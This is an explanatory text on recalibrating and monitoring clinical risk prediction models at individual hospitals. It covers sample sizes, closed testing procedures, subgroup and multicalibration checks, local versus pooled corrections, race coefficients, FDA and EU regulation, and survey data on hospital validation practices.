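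Rare outcomes need far larger samples if the margin of error is set as a proportion of the outcome's rate. *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a study of complications of ovarian cancer surgery, calculated that estimating an observed-to-expected ratio with a confidence interval 0.2 wide takes 1,538 patients at a base rate of 20% and 18,839 at 2%. But at a 2% base rate, that precision means knowing the rate to within 0.2 percentage points. If a hospital can accept a margin of 0.5 points, about 3,000 patients are enough.

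The Kawasaki study used the same published method, which required 330 children with 33 events, and it had 443 with 43. Even so, the intervals after recalibration were wide, at 0.66 to 1.53 for the observed-to-expected ratio and 0.29 to 0.99 for the slope. Meeting a calculated sample size ensures only the precision targeted in the calculation, so a study should report its target interval widths along with the number of patients.

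*Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* gives another way to choose the sample size, based on how much net benefit a site can expect to gain from a larger study.

### Choosing the smallest update the data support

A hospital might not know in advance whether it needs an intercept shift, logistic recalibration or a complete refit. If it tests each one separately against the original model, the chance of a false alarm grows, and with enough data the refit will often look significantly better even when a simple shift would do. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, propose a fixed order of tests:

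1. Compare the refitted model with the original. If the refit is not significantly better, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare the refit with an intercept shift. If the refit is not significantly better, use the shift.
3. Otherwise, compare the refit with logistic recalibration. If the refit is not significantly better, use logistic recalibration. If it is, use the refit.

Each comparison is a likelihood ratio test. The test statistic is twice the difference in total log loss. By chance alone, it would be about equal to the number of extra coefficients in the refit.

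One example was a model that predicts whether a prostate cancer is harmless enough to leave alone. It came from clinics where 20% of the cancers were harmless and was tested on 278 men from a screening programme, where 49% were. The refitted model fit the screening data far better than the original, with a test statistic of 326 for 8 extra coefficients. But it did little better than a simple intercept shift. That comparison gave a statistic of 7.3 for 7 extra coefficients, about what chance would produce, so the procedure selected the shift. This avoided worse calibration, because the refitted model had a calibration slope of 0.86 after adjustment for overfitting, while the shifted model had a slope of 1.01, closer to the ideal of 1.

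In simulations where the original model was correct, the procedure recommended an unnecessary update 5% to 8% of the time, close to the intended 5%. The higher rates occurred with small samples. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* extends the method to outcomes with more than two categories, which would suit a grader that assigns several grade levels.

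The procedure did less well when used repeatedly. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, used it to update a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They updated the model every quarter from 2010 to 2015 and tested each version on the next quarter's patients. A typical quarter had 456 patients and 60 deaths.

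| Strategy | Updates | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Closed testing | 12 | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.12 |
| Always shift the intercept | 24 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Always use logistic recalibration | 24 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Always refit | 24 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |

Closed testing required half as many updates, but five of its 12 updates were complete refits, each estimating 15 parameters from about 60 deaths. These refits probably caused most of the damage to the slope. When updates were at least six months apart, and each therefore included more patients, closed testing came close to simple recalibration but never beat it on the Brier score.

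The procedure is therefore better suited to a single decision based on several hundred events than to frequent small updates. A site with little data can skip the refit and choose among no change, an intercept shift and logistic recalibration. A hospital that can't see inside a vendor's model is limited to these three options anyway.

### Checking subgroups

An intercept shift can help most patients and harm some. Suppose the hospital's original score was already right for cancer patients. The shift would lower a correct 20% risk to 13%, and the improvement for everyone else would hide the error in the overall figures.

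Checking for this takes many labels. If cancer patients make up a tenth of the test sample and have the same base rate as everyone else, the sample includes 100 of them, with eight events. The margin for their calibration intercept is then ±0.72, so the hospital can detect only errors that at least double or halve the odds. To estimate this group's intercept as precisely as the whole sample's, it would need 10,000 patients in total.

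Checking many groups also makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent groups and a 5% false alarm rate for each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look miscalibrated when none is. The hospital should choose a few groups in advance, based on who might plausibly be harmed, and report an interval for each. A suspicious result is a reason to collect more labels from that group or to fit a partially pooled correction for it.

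Multicalibration is a stricter goal that requires the scores to be calibrated within every group on a list, including overlapping groups such as women, people over 80 and women over 80. The usual algorithms find the group and score range with the largest error, correct it, and repeat until no large errors remain.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves how much data this can take. To halve the overall calibration error, a site needs about four times as many cases. To halve the worst error across a list of groups, it can need about eight times as many if the list grows as the error target gets smaller. If the list is short and fixed, it again needs about four times as many, but the initial number of cases can be large because ten yes-or-no groups can overlap in up to 1,024 combinations.

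Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, each with 10 to 20 groups. On tables of personal data, such as income and credit records, the algorithms did not improve the worst group's calibration for simple neural networks. The algorithms helped more with large image and language datasets and with models that were already poorly calibrated. Ordinary logistic recalibration or isotonic regression sometimes worked nearly as well as multicalibration.

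Multicalibration algorithms also use labels that could have trained the original model, and *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) examines whether this is worthwhile. A hospital that bought its model doesn't face this choice, but with 80 events it has far too little data for multicalibration, so a few planned subgroup checks are more realistic.

### A plan for one hospital

The hospital in the example could introduce its correction in four stages.

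The software runs silently for four months, calculating scores that doctors don't see, so alerts can't alter the outcomes. The hospital uses this time to fix missing inputs and delays, and to count how many alerts each threshold would produce. It fits the shift to data from the first two months and tests it on data from the other two.

**Release rule.** Before the test months begin, the hospital writes down what the correction must achieve. The exact limits are its own choice.

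| Check | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score compared with the original | The whole 95% interval shows an improvement | 0.001 to 0.006 better: pass |
| Brier score compared with a constant | Lower | 0.064 against 0.074: pass |
| Net benefit at 15% | The interval rules out a loss of more than 0.005 | −0.004 to +0.018: pass |
| Workload | At most 150 alerts per 1,000 patients | 100: pass |
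| Planned subgroups | No clear sign that the correction made calibration worse | None found: pass |

If the correction passes, the hospital can refit the shift to all four months before release, which narrows the margin from ±0.23 to about ±0.16. The test is still a fair guide to how well the final version will work, because the hospital fixed the method in advance. If the correction fails, doctors can still use the score to rank patients, but not as a probability. The hospital then needs new patients for another test, because adjusting the correction until it passes on the old ones would turn the test data into fitting data.

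**Monitoring.** Staff can check the number of alerts every day because counting them requires no labels. A sudden jump often means that an input has changed. Outcomes take longer to arrive, and testing them monthly at the 5% level gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

The hospital can avoid this with a running total like the one described earlier for AI graders, updated after each patient. Suppose it is watching for a 50% rise in the odds of deterioration. Such a rise would take a patient's corrected risk from 13% to about 18.3%. If the patient deteriorates, the hospital multiplies the total by 18.3/13, or about 1.41. If not, it multiplies the total by 81.7/87, or about 0.94.

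The hospital can keep a second total to detect an equivalent fall. If it investigates when either total reaches 40, the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 1 in 20. The totals should include only patients below the alert threshold, whose outcomes the alerts can't have changed. Detecting a real 50% rise would then typically take about 860 patients, or seven to eight weeks. An alarm might also mean that the original shift was slightly wrong.

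Existing systems use simpler rules. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a COVID model that was checked against its latest 2,000 patients after every 500 new ones, and updated when the average gap between predicted and observed risk exceeded 3 percentage points. Elayan and colleagues cite a study in which monitoring a kidney injury model led to one retraining and two recalibrations in six years. The model was better calibrated this way than with yearly retraining.

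To be able to roll back a correction within minutes, the hospital keeps calculating the original score and stores every earlier version of the correction. It names someone with the authority to order a rollback and rehearses the switch before release. A new version of the vendor's model, a broken input or an alert count far outside the usual range should trigger an immediate rollback. If the running totals raise an alarm, the hospital should first review patient records, since the cause may be a change in coding.

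Returning to the original score is safe only if that score is still sound. If the problem is in the vendor's model or its inputs, the hospital should turn off the alerts and go back to the checks its nurses used before.

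## Should every site fit its own correction?

The hospital in the last example sees 500 patients a month, so it can fit and test a correction within four months. Many hospitals see far fewer. Even a large one may do better to fix the cause of an error than to adjust the scores. Researchers disagree about how much of this work each site should do itself.

### The case for testing at every site

Hospitals often choose a risk classifier because it passed an external validation, a test on data from outside the place where it was developed. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that such a test can't show whether the model will work at the next hospital. Researchers often choose test data because they are available, not because they resemble the places that will use the model. A vendor may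 sell the model across many regions based on results from a few datasets.

The problem is worse when a model's inputs reflect how a hospital works as well as how ill its patients are. Youssef and colleagues would question how a model for predicting readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because patients, care and record-keeping differ so much among those cities.

Under one proposal, each hospital would first test the model on its own past records. It would then run the model without showing staff the scores, compare the scores with what happens to patients, and use the new data to fine-tune the model. It would repeat the tests after deployment, because patients and practices change. Local tests can also show how staff respond to the model. Two hospitals with equally accurate alerts could benefit unequally if only one has nurses free to act on them.

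The sepsis studies support the call for local testing. The accuracy of Epic's first model varied widely across nine hospitals, and testing only one of them could not have revealed that. But Sepsis Watch ranked patients as well in Ohio as in North Carolina, so a local test will sometimes show that a site has nothing to fix.

### The case against reflexive recalibration

Swaminathan and colleagues object to reflexive recalibration, which they define as any mathematical adjustment of a miscalibrated model that ignores why it is miscalibrated. Researchers often do this when a model fails a local test.

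In Swaminathan and colleagues' main example, Hospital A builds Model X, which predicts whether a cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B finds that the model is miscalibrated for its own patients and recalibrates it, producing Model X*. The model is miscalibrated there because pathologists at the two hospitals evaluate tumours differently. The researchers describe five situations in which this could happen. The table adds which model suits Hospital B, assuming that pathology is the only difference and that B has enough data.

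| Situation | Better model at Hospital B | Better model elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Most hospitals use A's method | X* | Usually X |
| Most hospitals use B's method | X* | Usually X* |
| Both methods are common | X* | X or X*, depending on the method |
| A third method is also common | X* | X, X* or a third model, depending on the method |
| Most hospitals use A's method, and B is about to adopt it | X | Usually X |

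Swaminathan and colleagues conclude that switching to X* without investigating would cause outright harm in two of these situations, in both of which A's method is the norm. They also conclude that it would give poorer results than necessary where several methods are common. But most of that harm comes from using B's correction at other hospitals. For B's own patients, X* is the better model unless B is about to change its method.

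A local correction can do serious harm if the site later changes its grading method. Suppose B's pathologists grade tumours more severely than A's, so patients to whom Model X gives a 30% risk have a true risk of 20%. The corrected model, X*, multiplies the odds by 0.58 and gives the correct 20%. Once B adopts A's method, patients to whom Model X gives a 30% risk have a true risk of 30%, but X* still gives them 20%. Doctors might then withhold further treatment from some who need it. The hospital can't foresee this error from its past records, because they all come from the old method. Someone has to know that the correction was needed because of B's grading method, and that the method is about to change.

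A tool for predicting delirium is a real but less clear-cut example. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota developed it, then recalibrated it on newer patients from the same hospital. Venturini, Schmutz Gelsomino and colleagues tested both versions on 2,159 patients at a Swiss hospital (*Retrospective external validation of the Mayo Delirium Prediction tool*, 2026). The original was well calibrated there without adjustment, while the recalibrated version underestimated risk. The original also had a higher AUROC among medical patients (0.87 versus 0.78), but the two were almost equal among surgical patients (0.73 and 0.72).

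However, besides changing the calibration, the Mayo researchers had reduced a detailed fall-risk score to a yes or no, diagnosed delirium differently and used a smaller group of patients. Recalibrating the final score could not have lowered the AUROC this much by itself. The Swiss results show that a version updated for one hospital can do worse at another, but they don't isolate the effect of recalibration.

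### Checking without adjusting

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, and Nigam Shah of Stanford University co-wrote both. Youssef and colleagues mainly want each site to check its model. Swaminathan and colleagues mainly want sites to understand an error before adjusting for it, but they accept that recalibration would help in many cases.

Researchers disagree about whether every site can run its own study. Swaminathan and colleagues point out that about 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, and many of these units have fewer than five beds. They consider 5,000 separate validations of a sepsis model too slow and too expensive.

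Suppose a small unit treats 250 patients a year and 10% of them develop sepsis. A year of data would give the calibration intercept a margin of error of about ±0.41. The unit could probably detect a score whose odds were twice the true odds, but not one whose odds were 20% too high. Brown and colleagues note that the sample sizes that guidelines require for recalibration apply to validation too. A hospital with too few patients to recalibrate a model therefore often can't check it precisely.

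Even so, checking a score with little data is safer than always adjusting it. If the vendor's score is already right, a unit that always adjusts will add a typical error of 0.21 in log-odds, enough to turn a correct 20% into 17% or 24%. A unit that adjusts only when the error is statistically significant will leave a correct score alone about 95% of the time. Small sites therefore have reason to adjust less, but scarce data don't justify skipping the check.

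Youssef and colleagues suggest that even small amounts of local data can be valuable for adapting a model. This is more plausible for shifting the intercept than for refitting the whole model.

### How local should a correction be?

Calls for local correction rarely specify a scale. Swaminathan and colleagues ask whether "local" should mean a hospital, a city, a country or a continent. They expect patients in London to differ more from those in North East England than from those in Paris.

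Partial pooling avoids a strict choice between using data from one site and using data from many, but someone still has to decide which sites to pool, and being in the same region is not always a good enough reason to pool them.

Brown and colleagues also tested this with individual hospitals. They repeatedly drew four intensive care sites from one US region, built a model at the largest and compared three corrections at the others: the largest hospital's, a local one and one pooled across all four sites. In both the Northeast and the South, the largest hospital's correction was the worst at every smaller site. The local correction was better than the pooled one in three of six comparisons, worse in two and almost tied in one. Only one of these differences was large compared with its margin of error, and it favoured the local correction.

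Knowing the cause of an error can show which sites to pool. Suppose 40 small hospitals use Model X, and half grade tumours by A's method and half by B's. At each hospital, 100 patients have had surgery, and the cancer has returned in about 20% of them. The right intercept shift is 0 for hospitals that use A's method and −0.54 for those that use B's.

| Data used to fit the shift | Typical estimate for a hospital using B's method | Standard error |
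|---|---|---|
| That hospital only | −0.54 | 0.25 |
| All 40 hospitals | −0.27 | 0.04 |
| The 20 hospitals using B's method | −0.54 | 0.06 |

Pooling all the hospitals gives a precise estimate that is wrong for every one of them. It corrects a stated risk of 30% to about 25%, when the true risk is 30% at hospitals that use A's method and 20% at those that use B's. Pooling only the hospitals that use the same method gives an estimate that is precise and right. A new hospital could also choose the right correction on its first day by asking its pathologists how they grade tumours.

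Swaminathan and colleagues give a real example of such knowledge for prostate cancer. Research studies tend to record any family history, even a harmless cancer in an elderly distant relative. Clinics often note only striking cases, such as an aggressive cancer in a close relative at a young age. A recorded family history therefore implies a higher risk in clinic data than in research data. A hospital can find out how its staff record family history, and choose a suitable model, without waiting to see who develops cancer.

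Knowing why a model is miscalibrated can also show that a simple shift is not enough. Two dementia models still underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones after researchers refitted the intercept. The researchers thought this was because the models were developed on younger people, and body weight and cholesterol relate to dementia differently at different ages. Fixing that would require changing how the models use those inputs.

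Many explanations of why a risk score is off are plausible guesses made after the fact. For example, researchers have suggested that one prostate cancer model underestimated risk because doctors now take 12 samples per biopsy instead of six, pathologists grade more cancers as serious, and clinics record family history differently. All three could be true, but a hospital would still need outcome data, from its own patients or from similar sites, to know how far to move the score.

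Swaminathan and colleagues accept that sites may lack the expertise or data to find every cause, but they think even a partial explanation helps. A hospital can still reasonably correct a large, well-measured error without an explanation, but it should then check the correction more often, because an unknown cause can disappear without warning.

### Separate corrections for ethnic groups

Researchers developed the Framingham model, which predicts heart disease, in a mostly white population. Swaminathan and colleagues describe a 2001 study that found the model overestimated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. A later study found that it underestimated risk for Indigenous Australians. Both teams recalibrated the model for the groups they studied without discussing why its estimates were wrong.

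Giving a group its own intercept is equivalent to adding a race coefficient to the model:

log-odds(p′) = log-odds(p) + a × (1 for members of the group, 0 for everyone else)

Suppose a is −0.5, and two patients have the same age, blood pressure and cholesterol. The model gives both a 20% risk, but the correction lowers the estimate to 13% for the patient who belongs to the group. If doctors offer a drug at a risk of 15% or more, only the other patient will be offered it. Swaminathan and colleagues say that such coefficients are generally frowned on in medicine unless there is a strong causal reason for them.

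Leaving the error in place can also harm patients. If a model understates risk for Indigenous Australians, some will miss treatment they need. A group intercept assigns the same adjustment to everyone in the group and copies any bias in the records, such as diagnoses that doctors miss more often in one group than in another. A better correction would use whatever raises the group's risk, perhaps smoking or poor access to care, because those factors vary within the group and can change.

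Broad ethnic categories can also hide important differences. *Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia* (2026) recalibrated four models separately for African migrants, residents of Soweto in South Africa, and people in northern Sweden. Afterwards, FINDRISK had the smallest calibration error of the four for the migrants and the Swedes but the largest in Soweto. The pattern was reversed for DESIR. The errors averaged only about one or two percentage points, but a single "African" correction would still have missed this difference.

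A hospital can check a risk score for errors in particular groups without adding a race coefficient to it. In *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, researchers at the University of California, Davis compared predicted and actual hospital admissions and emergency visits by race and ethnicity, gender and neighbourhood. If predictions and outcomes differ for a group, that is a reason to look for a cause.

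### What does official guidance ask of hospitals?

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published guidance titled *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It advises hospitals to ensure that algorithms are "appropriately tuned and/or tested on local data". The wording allows a hospital to test a model without adjusting it.

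Guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI says that before buying a tool, a hospital should ask how the vendor tested it and whether the vendor will tune or validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. Once the tool is in use, staff should check it more often if it influences clinical decisions than if it only helps with paperwork. The hospital should also arrange to hear about model updates, which might require an extra check. The guidance sets no limits for calibration error, and *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, describes it as non-binding.

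CHAI (2026) followed this in May 2026 with playbooks on eight topics, including risk assessment and dealing with vendors. The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification the next week. The certification covers how hospitals monitor and validate AI but does not certify individual products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. A certified hospital could therefore still have a poorly calibrated score.

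Small providers may struggle to follow the advice about vendors. CHCANYS, which represents community health centres in New York State, lists weak data systems and limited power to negotiate contracts among their difficulties.

### Who is responsible for a corrected score?

A site that alters a product's output may take on some of the maker's legal duties. This could affect many hospitals. About half of the US hospitals that used AI in 2025 reported using tools they had developed themselves, but Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) think most of these tools were probably modified commercial models (*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*).

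The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates only some risk scores as medical devices. Since 2022, US law has let device makers seek approval for changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes each change, how the maker will test it, and its benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. The FDA's guidance on AI devices, finalised in December 2024, allows a plan to include different changes at different sites, so a maker could include local recalibration.

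Such a plan authorises changes by the maker, not by a hospital acting alone. Under FDA rules, anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use is a remanufacturer and takes on duties similar to the maker's. Whether a new intercept is a significant change probably depends on its effect. A correction that stops some patients from triggering alerts is harder to call minor than a note beside the original score.

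EU law takes a similar approach. Under the Medical Device Regulation, anyone who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance assumes the maker's obligations. Under the AI Act, an organisation becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system if it makes a "substantial modification". This is a change that the original provider did not plan for in its assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. High-risk uses include evaluating what students have learned, so a university that alters an AI grader may, like a hospital, have to consider whether it has taken on the provider's legal role. In both the US and the EU, a site is in a stronger legal position if the maker has already planned and tested the kind of correction it wants to use.

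### How many hospitals check their models?

In 2024, 82% of US hospitals using predictive models had checked at least a few of them for accuracy on data from their own hospital or health system, and 71% had checked most or all, according to a national survey reported in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). The table shows which hospitals had checked most or all of their models.

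| Hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 71% |
| Members of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% |
| Using the leading records vendor | 69% | 80% |
| Using another records vendor | 53% | 52% |

The improvement came from hospitals in larger systems and from customers of the leading vendor. Independent hospitals, which have no network to supply extra labels or staff, did not improve.

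Fewer hospitals checked most or all of their models for bias (57%) or monitored them after deployment (58%). *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey but also counted hospitals whose models were separate from their records software. A third of the hospitals in its analysis did none of the three checks for most of their models.

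These figures probably overstate how many hospitals know whether their scores are calibrated. Only about half of hospitals answered the survey, though the researchers weighted the results to adjust for nonresponse. A hospital could report a check done on its whole network's data, even if the model worked badly at that hospital. The survey's examples of accuracy were sensitivity and specificity, so a hospital could truthfully report a check without comparing stated risks with outcomes. The survey had no question about whether hospitals had recalibrated any scores.
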